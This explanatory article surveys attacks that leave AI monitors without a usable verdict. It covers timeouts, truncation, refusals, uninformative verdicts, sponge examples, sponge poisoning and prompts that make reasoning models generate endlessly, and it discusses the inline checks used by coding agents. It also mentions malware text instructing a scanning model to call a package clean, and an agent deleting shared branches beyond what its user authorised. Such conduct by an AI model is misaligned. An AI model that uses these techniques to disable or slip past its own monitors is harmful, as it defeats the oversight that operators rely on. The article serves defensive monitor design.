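# Adversarial inputs that disable AI monitors

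## What a monitor does, and how an input can leave it without a verdict

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that checks what another system reads, writes or does. Companies use monitors to screen chatbot requests and replies, and to stop dangerous actions by AI agents (systems that run commands and use tools on a person's behalf). Filters, guardrails, scanners and judges are all kinds of monitor. Each is meant to return a verdict, meaning a usable answer such as "allow", "block" or a risk score.

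Most attacks on monitors try to get a harmful item judged harmless. An attacker can also send an input that leaves the monitor without a usable verdict. The monitor might run too long, produce nonsense, decline to answer, or answer no better than chance. The surrounding software then determines what happens to the harmful item, and some designs let it through.

### One action through an inline check

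Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check in enough detail to trace one action through it. In an example from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern matching and issued a command to delete them. Nobody can undo that deletion, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

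In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, but the classifier checks a shell command like this one before it runs. Software first assembles the text that the classifier will read, which consists of fixed instructions, the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also leaves out the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile text.

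In the first stage, the model writes a single token (the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes), either "yes" to block or "no" to allow. After a "yes", the model reads the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides. A parser, an ordinary piece of code, extracts the verdict from the model's output, and a rule then either lets the command run or sends the agent a denial and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a human.

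This kind of check is an inline monitor, which must give a verdict before the action can proceed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that rules on any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works.

Each step can fail. The assembled text may be too long for the model, so that part of it never reaches the model. The model may run past its time limit, or the service that hosts it may return an error. The output may contain neither answer, which leaves the parser with nothing to extract. Finally, the rule may not cover a result that is neither "allow" nor "block". According to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a blog post on the code, Claude Code's parser has a third outcome, "unparseable", which also covers errors and timeouts and which the rule treats as a block.

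Ordinary error rates do not show how often a monitor fails to return a verdict. Anthropic found that the full two-stage check blocked 0.4% of the harmless commands in a set of 10,000 real commands from its own staff, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If a system blocks commands when the classifier times out, a timeout on a harmless command counts as a false positive (a harmless item flagged). If it allows them, a timeout on a harmful command counts as a false negative (a harmful item passed). Either way, the error rate combines missing verdicts with wrong ones. For Codex, OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials, and the agent receives a notice that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

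### Fooling a monitor and disabling it

In computer security, Ptacek and Newsham drew this distinction in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. An attack on a detector's accuracy makes it report an intrusion that never happened or miss one that did, while an attack on its availability stops it from working.

Malware authors now try both to get wrong verdicts from scanners built on language models and to stop them from reaching a verdict at all. The security company ESET described several cases in 2026. One malicious software package contained text telling any model that read it to report the package as clean. In another package, the main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code began, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take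 in at once), which doesn't require persuading the model of anything.

Disabling a monitor is in one respect easier than steering it to a chosen answer, because any failure will do. But it helps the attacker only if a missing verdict lets the item through, or if nobody notices that the checking has stopped.

Researchers have studied slowness more than the other forms. Sponge examples, for example, are inputs crafted to increase the energy or time a model uses to process them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the excessive output that such attacks cause into two regimes. In "overthinking", the model stays on its task and stops normally, but only after much needless elaboration. In "unbounded drift", the task no longer governs the text, and the model falls into loops or keeps extending its own output. The difference matters when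 setting a time limit, because an overthinking monitor will probably reach a verdict if the system waits long enough, whereas a drifting one may never do so.

The next form is the cut-off, which happens when a monitor reaches a length limit. A monitor that reasons before it decides gives its verdict last, so a cap on output can cut the verdict off. In auto mode, an attacker could prolong the reasoning stage but not the single-token stage, and the reasoning stage runs only on commands that the single-token stage has flagged. Input can also be cut off. ESET warns that a model may receive only part of an oddly structured file, and may then correctly judge that part harmless.

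Garbled output contains words or symbols but no verdict that a parser can find. A refusal is fluent text that also lacks a verdict. Language models decline certain requests, and at least one group of attackers has planted such a request in a malicious script, apparently to make a scanner stop before giving a verdict. The harm depends on the parser. A parser that accepts only "malicious" or "clean" will report an error, but one that only searches the reply for the word "malicious" will not find it and will pass the file.

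A monitor may also go on producing well-formed verdicts that mean nothing. Suppose it blocks 30% of harmful items and 30% of harmless ones. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after a "block" = odds of harm before × P(block | harmful) / P(block | harmless),

and here the ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, so the verdict leaves the odds where they were. Every answer parses, and the log looks like that of a working monitor.

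Lastly, a monitor that raises too many false alarms may work exactly as built and still protect nothing, because its users switch it off or stop reading its alerts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, drew this lesson from OpenAI's automated code reviewer: "A system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed." They accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, likewise says it replaced approval prompts with a classifier because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

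Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which probably concern safe commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. By the formula above, a human approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by roughly 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89, so it provides almost no information. This is only a rough indication, because the two figures come from different settings. Anthropic was also making the case for its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users may do better than 13.6%, because a developer working on real code has more to lose than a paid tester in an artificial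 project.

The forms differ in the trace they leave for an operator to find.

| Form of disabling | What reaches the parser | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Nothing within the time limit | A timeout |
| Output cut off | Reasoning without a verdict | A parsing error |
| Input cut off | A normal verdict on part of the item | None, unless the software records the cut |
| Garbled | Text without a verdict | A parsing error |
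| Refused | A fluent refusal | A parsing error if the parser is strict, otherwise none |
| Well-formed but uninformative | A normal verdict | None |
| Too many false alarms | Normal verdicts that people ignore, or nothing once they switch the monitor off | No error, at most a changed setting |

### Failing open, failing closed and failing silently

When a verdict is missing, a system that fails open lets the item through, and one that fails closed blocks or holds it. Ptacek and Newsham note that people mostly used these terms for firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. When a fail-open firewall crashes, the network stays reachable and anyone can get in. A good firewall fails closed, so a crash cuts the network off.

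Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, traces the preference for failing closed to a 1975 paper in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for secure design. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless specific conditions permit it. Part of the argument is that faults are easier to notice in such a system, because they tend to keep out people who should get in, and somebody soon notices. When a mechanism instead picks out whom to exclude, a fault tends to let the wrong people in, which can go unnoticed for as long as everyone uses the system normally.

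A monitor fails silently when it stops doing its job and nothing in the system shows it. A system can fail open without failing silently, for example by letting an item through after a timeout but also alerting an engineer. Failing closed usually gets noticed even without an alert, because people whose tasks have stopped will complain. An uninformative verdict doesn't trigger the rule for missing verdicts, whether that rule is to fail open or closed, because a verdict did arrive. The operator has to find the fault some other way, such as by sending canaries, which are test items with a known right answer.

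Failing closed also lets anyone who can prevent a verdict stop harmless work. Ptacek and Newsham describe a similar problem in detectors that respond to an attack by cutting off its apparent source. An attacker who forges traffic from the network's own name servers, which translate names into addresses, can get the detector to cut off servers that everyone depends on. Massacci doubts that denying access is always the safe default when computers control cars and planes. This objection is weaker for a coding agent, since a blocked command usually just causes a delay.

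All of this assumes an inline monitor. A monitor that reviews records after the fact cannot fail closed in the ordinary sense, because the command has already run by the time the verdict goes missing. Auto mode has a check of each kind. When an agent tries to hand part of a task to a second agent, the classifier can deny the handover. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but Anthropic explains that a flag at that point only attaches a warning to the results.

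When a monitor reviews actions only after they happen, the most a designer can do is make a missing review block a later step. The system might hold the results, suspend the agent's permissions, or queue the unread record for a person to review. ESET similarly advises that a lack of output should trigger further checks. Without such a safeguard, operators who see only alerts can't tell an unread record from a clean one.

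### Intrusion detectors that stopped looking

The intrusion detectors of the 1990s already had this weakness. They analyzed copies of network traffic rather than relaying it, which made them easy to install but also, as Ptacek and Newsham put it, "inherently fail-open". An attacker who crashed the detector or starved it of resources could then attack the network undetected.

An attacker could exhaust the detector's resources because it has to read the traffic of every machine on the network and keep track of what each one is doing with it, while each machine handles only its own. The attacker could look for the operations that used the most resources and force the detector to repeat them until it ran out of processing time, memory or disk space. Some detectors could be defeated without being overloaded. They pieced connections together in order of arrival and ignored the sequence numbers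 on the packets (the small units in which networks carry data), so a steady stream of junk alongside the real connection made their reconstruction meaningless. Such a detector kept running and reported nothing wrong, an early case of a monitor producing well-formed but worthless output.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, measured what overload does to Bro, an open-source detector that companies and universities used in production. Like much other software, Bro stored what it had seen in hash tables. A hash table computes a short number from each item and uses it to assign the item to one of many "buckets". With ordinary traffic, the items spread out, each bucket holds only a few, and storing *n* items takes time proportional to *n*. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search through all the earlier items each time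 it adds one, and the total time grows with *n*². Bro's method of computing the number was simple and public, so an attacker could work out in advance which packets would land in the same bucket.

On the test machine, Bro normally processed about 1,200 connection-opening packets a second, but only 24 under attack. The attack packets took 44.5 minutes of processor time, compared with 0.86 minutes for the same number of harmless packets. The ratio of these times, called the amplification, was about 52.

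With live traffic, this slowdown made Bro miss packets. They arrived faster than Bro could read them, the queue filled, and the operating system discarded the rest. At 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, Bro lost 31% of the packets. When Crosby and Wallach rearranged the same attack so that each search ran longer, it lost 71%. At 64 and 160 kilobits a second, the losses were 75% and 78%. Bro missed almost all new packets while it worked through its backlog, then caught up, and the cycle repeated with a longer search. Discarded packets raise no alerts, whatever they contain, and Crosby and Wallach remark that the method would make an excellent prelude to another attack.

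The hardware was modest even for its time, and a plain flood of about 400 kilobits a second would have overwhelmed it. The crafted packets overwhelmed it at a twenty-fifth of that rate. Bro was running only its check for port scans (attempts to find open entry points), and in production it would have had more to do.

Bro could also analyse recorded traffic, where the same attack had a milder effect. An hour of the slowest attack traffic would take 1.6 hours to analyse instead of three minutes, and an hour at 1.5 megabits a second would take a week instead of five hours. Because a complete recording loses no traffic, the monitor can still reach a verdict, though it may come too late to be useful. A monitor that reads a live stream and cannot recover the traffic it misses never reaches a verdict on that traffic.

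Crosby and Wallach offered two kinds of remedy. A program can use an algorithm whose worst case an attacker cannot predict, or it can detect that it is in its worst case and respond. The first was easy for hash tables, because a program can mix in a secret random number when it starts, which prevents the attacker from working out which packets will collide. There is no similarly easy change for a language model, because the length of its answer depends on text the attacker writes. That leaves detection, which in practice usually means a time limit or a cap on output. Both limit computation by stopping the monitor before it has answered.

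## Sponge examples, inputs that are expensive to process

Crosby and Wallach's attack on Bro worked because packets of the same size can take very different amounts of computation to process. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, found that the same is true of inputs to neural networks, and searched for inputs that take more computation. Researchers already knew many ways to make a network answer wrongly or leak private data, but according to Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, nobody had fully considered attacks on a network's availability before *Sponge Examples*.

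The networks in the study translated text, classified text or classified images. None of them served as a monitor, but many monitors are text classifiers with a similar design.

### How text of the same length comes to cost more

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar word splits into several. Unusual text can therefore take more tokens than ordinary text of the same length, an effect called token inflation. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a 16-letter name for a phobia, which takes four tokens. A single typing mistake raises that to seven, and a string of the same length made of isolated letters and punctuation takes 16.

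Extra tokens especially increase the computation needed for attention, the step in which the model compares every token with every other. If 1,000 characters of ordinary English make 250 tokens, attention requires 250 × 250 = 62,500 comparisons. If another 1,000 characters break into 1,000 tokens, it requires 1,000,000, or 16 times as many.

The cost of the whole model rises by less, because the rest of its work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For one layer of a standard transformer (the design behind most language models), the usual rough count of arithmetic operations is

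24*nd*² + 4*n*²*d*,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is how many values represent each token. The second term is attention. In a small classifier with *d* = 768, going from 250 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the total by about 4.6. With much longer texts, attention dominates and a fourfold increase in tokens comes closer to costing 16 times as much.

The other way to increase computation is to make the output longer. A translation model runs once for each token it writes, so even a short input takes more computation if it leads to a long translation. This doesn't work on a classifier that returns only a label.

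### What the search found

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find sponge examples. It starts with a pool of random texts, keeps the ones that require the most processing, recombines and alters them, and repeats. They scored each text by the estimated number of operations it required when they had access to the model's internals, and by measured time or energy when they didn't. They ran the texts on an Intel server processor, a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and a simulator of a custom chip.

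The table gives results on the graphics card for the longest inputs tested, which were 50 characters for the classifiers and 15 for the translators. Each figure is a multiple of the result for natural text of the same length. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
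| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French (2014 benchmark) | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2016 benchmark) | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to German (2018 benchmark) | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian (2019 benchmark) | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of about 30 times, is the top of this range. On the first two classification tasks, energy only about doubled and time rose by less than a third. Random text did almost as well as evolved text on these tasks, so an attacker would hardly need a search. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to "simple barrage jamming". For the German translators, random text required little extra processing, but evolved text required far more, probably because the search found inputs that led to long outputs.

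They then tried the attack on a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator, knowing only how long each answer took. With inputs fixed at 50 characters, the response time rose from an average of 1 millisecond for natural text to as much as 6 seconds, a 6,000-fold increase. Four separate runs all found very slow inputs. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, and the service still reported more than 90% confidence in its translations of sponge examples. The project used about 200,000 paid queries, and the researchers notified Microsoft.

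The factor of 6,000 is so large in large part because the baseline was tiny. For this reason, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises reporting the baseline along with the ratio. For an inline monitor, the six-second delay matters more than the ratio because it could exceed the monitor's time limit.

An attacker who cannot query a monitor has to develop inputs on another model and hope they also work on the monitor. In this study, the effect transferred weakly. Sponge examples evolved against one translation model raised its GPU energy use 41-fold, but raised that of three other translation models only 1.8- to 2.8-fold.

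### Images that leave fewer zeros

Image classifiers usually scale every image to the same size and return one label, so neither the input nor the output can grow. Shumailov and colleagues instead targeted activation sparsity, the share of a network's neurons that output zero. In many vision networks, a neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip the multiplication and avoid moving the zero to and from memory. Avoiding the memory access can save a lot of energy. The simulator used in the study assumed 1,950 picojoules for reading or writing one number in main memory and 3.7 for a multiplication. If an image makes more neurons active, the chip skips fewer of these operations and uses more energy.

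Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, worked out why flat, evenly coloured images have this effect. The first layers respond to patterns such as edges, so on a flat image nearly all their responses lie close to zero. A normalisation step then turns each response *x* into

γ(*x* − μ)/*s* + β,

where all four constants come from training. If γ is positive, the result is positive whenever *x* is greater than μ − β*s*/γ. In common networks this threshold is more often below zero than above it, so a tight cluster of responses around zero tends to end up positive, and those neurons stay active. A patterned image produces a wider spread of responses, and many of them fall below the threshold and become zeros.

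In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, 59% of the relevant neuron outputs were above zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for sponge images made by the two 2020 methods, and 71% for flat images with faint random noise. The older methods took about 25 minutes to make one image for this network, while the flat images took almost no time to make. Müller and Quiring also picked the 100 photographs with the highest activity from a set of 50,000, and these reached 68%, so an attacker could use images that look normal.

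Across seven classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues measured an energy increase of only 1–3% in the simulator, too little to observe reliably on a graphics card. By their figures, skipping zeros saved 13% of the energy that ResNet-18 would otherwise use on natural images, so an image that activated every neuron could raise consumption by at most about 15% (1/0.87 − 1). The limit is about 41% for DenseNet-161, which saved the most. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results, though Müller and Quiring came close to the original activity levels when they rebuilt the attacks. Even increases at these limits would rarely make a monitor miss a deadline, and ordinary graphics cards generally don't skip these zeros.

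### Monitors with a short, fixed answer

A small text classifier used as a monitor returns a label or a score, so the compute it uses depends on the number of tokens it reads. A cap on input tokens therefore limits the compute per input, but that limit can be far above the average. In the pronoun task, energy use rose 27-fold even though the answer was short. Operators should measure how much compute the worst full-length input uses on the complete system, because measurements of typical traffic won't show this.

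Whether the extra cost disables the monitor depends on how much slack it has. If a classifier normally takes 50 milliseconds and has a limit of two seconds, a single request times out only at an amplification of 40. A busy monitor can fail much sooner, because requests wait in a queue. If a fraction *f* of requests are sponge examples with amplification *A*, the average cost per request becomes

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

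times the normal cost. A monitor that usually runs at half its capacity falls behind once this reaches 2. At an amplification of 2, every request would have to be a sponge example, but at 27 about 4% of them would be enough. A limit on the number of requests may not catch this, since the attacker makes each request more expensive without sending more of them.

The cap has to come before the step that takes a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a stage from limits on the results that leave it. In their example, lowering an object detector's cap on reported detections from 300 to 10 did not reduce the number of candidates it had to compare first. A text monitor similarly needs a limit on the tokens entering the model. A limit on characters is looser, because the same number of characters can produce four times as many tokens.

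A cap on input length limits computation but leaves any text beyond the cap unread. Many classifiers of RoBERTa's generation read at most 512 tokens, which is about 2,000 characters of ordinary English but only 512 characters of text inflated to one token per character. If the software silently drops the rest, a "clean" verdict covers only the part that the classifier read. Files padded to fill a language model's context window exploit the same weakness. The software should record which part went unread and treat that part as having no verdict.

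A monitor can also divide the text into windows and check each one. Four windows of 250 tokens need 250,000 attention comparisons, while a single pass over 1,000 tokens needs 1,000,000. With windows of a fixed size, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the text's length. Harmful content split across two windows may seem harmless in both, which is a reason to let them overlap. The operator still needs to limit the number of windows, and any text beyond that limit again goes unread.

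### Networks altered to waste energy

In sponge poisoning, the attacker tampers with the network itself, so that ordinary inputs become expensive. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. Training normally adjusts a network to minimise its prediction error. For a small share of the training updates, the dishonest trainer minimises

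prediction error − λ × number of active neurons,

so the network learns to stay accurate while keeping as many neurons active as possible. A larger λ gives more weight to wasting energy.

On two networks and three image datasets, simulated energy use rose by 12–57%, while accuracy either improved or fell by less than three percentage points. In the most affected network, the energy saved by skipping zeros fell from 37% to 2%. The results were similar whether the attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the updates. The effect was larger than with sponge images because the attacker could change the network's weights, which an input cannot do. Cinà and colleagues could undo much of the damage by reversing the sign of the energy term and training further, but a full repair took as much computation as training a new model.

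Gu and colleagues also describe SkipSponge, which alters a network after training and needs less than 1% of the training data. It raised energy use by 1.4–13.1%. If a monitor contains such a network, neither checking the inputs nor testing only accuracy will reveal the problem. An operator who buys or downloads a monitor can instead compare its energy use with that of a trusted model of the same design, on the same inputs and hardware.

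Neuron activity matters more in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. Chips built for these networks use energy roughly in proportion to the number of pulses, which makes them attractive for battery-powered devices such as security cameras. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks that recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. Tailoring each input individually raised the number of pulse-driven operations 1.5- to 2.6-fold and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged. Tailoring a gesture recording took about four minutes on a powerful graphics card, which is too slow to keep up with a live sensor.

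They also computed a single fixed disturbance for each network, in about a minute, and applied it to every input. This raised the number of operations by only 9–24% and changed 9–27% of predictions. They estimated that on Intel's Loihi chip, the tailored attack would raise the energy used to classify one gesture from 9.0 to 22.2 millijoules. They counted only pulse-driven operations and didn't measure a physical chip. The tailored attack could drain the battery of a monitor on such a device while its verdicts stayed correct, so accuracy checks wouldn't reliably reveal it. Alarms for slow answers wouldn't either, because two of the three networks reached their decisions earlier under the attack.

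### The energy cutoff

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring before deployment how much time or energy natural inputs take to process, and using this to set a cutoff. An input that exceeds the cutoff produces an error message. This limits the time or energy each input can use, and they expected it to be enough in many cases where the threat is a drained battery.

When a monitor cuts off an expensive input, however, it returns an error instead of a verdict. If the system fails open, the cutoff protects the hardware but lets the unchecked item through. Shumailov and colleagues recognised a similar problem in self-driving cars, where stopping the vision system doesn't make the road safe. They recommended designing such systems for the worst case and adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the driver. A monitor could likewise hold the item and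 alert an operator.

The cutoff is also hard to set. A strict limit would reject some harmless texts that need unusually many tokens, such as computer code or writing in a language the tokenizer handles poorly, while a looser limit leaves attackers more room. In sponge poisoning, an attacker who knows the limit can lower λ until the network just passes. A customer also can't easily guess the right limit in advance, because clean networks in Cinà and colleagues' tests used anywhere from 63% to 77% of the energy they would have needed without skipping zeros.

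Time and energy also vary between machines. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes saw differences of up to tenfold between two servers with similar configurations. A token count is the same on every machine with the same tokenizer, and software can check it before the model starts.

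## Prompts that keep a language model generating

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, until it produces a special stop token or reaches a length limit. Software can count the tokens in the input before the model starts, but the length of the answer isn't known until the model stops. A monitor that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict can therefore take very different amounts of time on two inputs of the same length.

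The time for one answer is roughly

reading time + output tokens × time per token.

A model usually reads its input quickly because it processes all of it at once. Writing 200 tokens at 50 a second takes a monitor another 4 seconds. If an attack makes the output 31.5 times as long, as in the strongest result of *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), writing takes 126 seconds. Gu and colleagues note that writing time grows only in proportion to the number of output tokens, so the attacker gains by adding tokens rather than by making each one much slower to generate.

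The attacker doesn't need the model to write any particular text, only to make the stop token unlikely. If its probability were the same, *h*, at every step, the average output under a limit of *B* tokens would be

(1 − (1 − *h*)^*B*) / *h*.

If a model stops with probability *h* = 1/200 at each step and the length limit is high, its expected output is about 200 tokens. With *h* = 1/6,300 and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it is about 5,800. In a real model the probability changes from step to step, but the attacks below all work by keeping it low for many steps.

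### How a prompt prolongs the output

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two regimes, overthinking and unbounded drift, but one can follow the other. A model may start with needless but relevant reasoning and end in a loop. They classify such a case by whatever mainly keeps the output going.

Researchers understand drift better than overthinking, partly because overthinking looks like normal reasoning carried too far. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, once a model has repeated a passage, the probability that it will repeat the passage again rises quickly. Several studies trace this to components that copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current words and promoting whatever followed them. Neurons in later layers amplify the effect. Another explanation is that a model falls back on repetition when it can't find a plausible continuation.

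In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a copy of the model to search for a short string that lowered the stop token's probability at every position in the text. They also required the string and its continuation to form text the model was likely to generate, because otherwise one unexpected token could end the output early. The strings they found were mostly incoherent.

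In tests on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, attack prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal. The increase was largest in models tuned to follow instructions, which usually answer briefly. One of these, Samantha, averaged 314 tokens on normal prompts and 3,952 under attack, close to its limit of 4,096.

The effect depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. On StableLM, 98% of the attacked outputs reached the limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% at 0.7. Outputs tended to be either very long or very short, such as a statement that the model hadn't understood. An operator who sets a low temperature to get consistent verdicts from a monitor would make this attack easier.

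Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RECUR*, studied how overthinking turns into a loop. They took easy school maths problems and asked reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) about them in a way that assumed something false about the answer. The models often went back and forth between the right answer and the false assumption. To measure how close a model was to looping, Wang and colleagues defined "recursive entropy" as

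probability of the chosen token / entropy of the prediction for the next one,

where entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. The ratio is high when the model is confident in a token and that token leaves it confident about what comes next. During ordinary reasoning on these questions, the ratio fell. When the researchers steered the model towards tokens with a high ratio, it rose. That rise is partly built in, but the steering did produce loops in 20 of 60 attempts, while the false questions produced none without it.

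Wang and colleagues then turned those 20 runs into prompts that worked without steering. The prompts increased average reasoning from 521 to 6,089 tokens on one open model, and from 649 to 6,552 on OpenAI's o1 at its high-effort setting. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than 64,000 tokens and the service returned no reasoning text. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes sampling more random, shortened the average reasoning by 41–77% on the three open models.

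Long outputs also take up memory, because the server stores intermediate results for every token until the request ends. In Wang and colleagues' test, a single graphics card running one of the models could hold 467 ordinary requests at once, but only 58 attack requests. Its total output fell from 7,327 to 676 tokens a second.

### Decoy problems in documents

An attacker can also give the model extra work. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy problems, with a plausible reason to solve them, in documents that an assistant retrieves to answer a user's question. The assistant works through the decoy in its reasoning, which the user often can't see, and then answers the original question. The best decoys were long tasks with many small steps that the model could check. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems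 from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Decoys increased o1's reasoning from 160 to 7,440 tokens (46-fold) on one set of questions about short passages, and from 570 to 7,150 tokens (13-fold) on another. Every answer in the first set was still correct. The decoys added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the first ratio is higher mostly because the baseline was lower. A monitor that normally reasons briefly could have a similarly large proportional increase.

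Decoys worked less well on some coding agents. Kumar and colleagues put them in project files and in "skill" files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. The skill files had the largest effect, increasing the amount of reasoning 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Decoys in program code increased Claude Code's reasoning by only about 10%. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

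Newer models were not more resistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, produced 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, produced 3,900.

Other researchers have used contradictions instead of puzzles. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for logically inconsistent problems that make a small open model write longer answers. The same problems lengthened the answers of large commercial models. *CODE* (2026) describes planting contradictory material in the documents that an assistant retrieves. Attacks through documents matter most for monitors, because an attacker usually can't change a monitor's instructions but can often write part of the text it checks.

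### The Chatter Attack

Most earlier attacks with optimised strings were designed to control a long stretch of output, which is hard to do reliably because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Miao and colleagues tried to control only the first few words. They searched for a short string that, placed before a question, makes a reasoning model begin by expressing doubt.

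Doubt at the beginning may fade over thousands of tokens, so they added two conditions to the search. Whenever the model reconsiders, it should pay strong attention to those opening words, and it should stay uncertain about each next token. The value of uncertainty follows from how a model computes probabilities:

log P(stop) = *A* − entropy,

where *A* is the amount by which the model's raw score for the stop token exceeds the average score, weighted by probability. For a given *A*, a more uncertain model is less likely to stop. In an ablation on one model, the doubtful opening alone raised the average output from 424 to 8,088 tokens, and the two extra conditions brought it to 13,346.

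The main version of the attack needs a copy of the target model. A second version, Chatter-BPO, works without access to the target's internals. It uses a statistical model of earlier attempts to choose which string to try next.

Miao and colleagues tested both on three open reasoning models, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. They used 100 to 120 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering maths (GSM8K, MATH-500 and MathQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and programming (HumanEval). They compared the results with those of 12 other methods, including Engorgio, four variants of OverThink and an attack by Geiping and colleagues that makes a model repeat itself. The table gives average output in tokens.

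| Model and benchmark | Normal | Best other method | Chatter | Chatter-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), GSM8K | 424 | 1,457 | 13,346 | 7,847 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), MATH-500 | 1,271 | 2,357 | 9,578 | 6,661 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), MathQA | 411 | 1,156 | 7,429 | 7,338 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), MMLU-Pro | 1,495 | 1,761 | 6,638 | 4,251 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), HumanEval | 1,555 | 3,297 | 5,788 | 5,516 |
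| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 991 | 2,748 | 3,298 | 3,150 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 3,007 | 4,267 | 5,303 | 4,800 |
| QwQ-32B, MathQA | 3,956 | 4,980 | 6,915 | 4,812 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 253 | 1,055 | 1,980 | 1,183 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 390 | 1,259 | 1,893 | 2,439 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MathQA | 113 | 785 | 911 | 821 |

The paper's headline increases, 31.5-fold for Chatter and 18.5-fold for Chatter-BPO, come from the first row. In the other rows, Chatter lengthened the output by a factor of 1.7 to 18. The effect was smallest on QwQ-32B, which already writes long answers. Engorgio did slightly better than Chatter-BPO on MathQA with that model.

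In the most extreme case, generation time rose about 22-fold, from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds, which was less than the increase in output length. Chatter-BPO's outputs were about 40% shorter but took almost as long, at 91.7 seconds. The time per token varied, so the simple formula gives only a rough estimate of the delay.

Accuracy also fell, from 92.5% to 16.4% for the DeepSeek model on MATH-500. Miao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to outputs that reached the length limit before giving a final answer. A monitor that reached its limit this way would return no verdict.

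Strings developed on small models had a modest effect on larger ones. On three maths benchmarks, they made OpenAI's o3 produce outputs 1.9 to 2.7 times as long. The full DeepSeek-R1 produced outputs about 1.2 times as long on GSM8K and 1.4 times as long on MathQA. Chatter-BPO had a larger effect when Miao and colleagues tested it on the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outputs became about 12 times as long on GSM8K, growing from 240 to 2,860 tokens, and about 2.6 to 3.2 times as long on three harder benchmarks.

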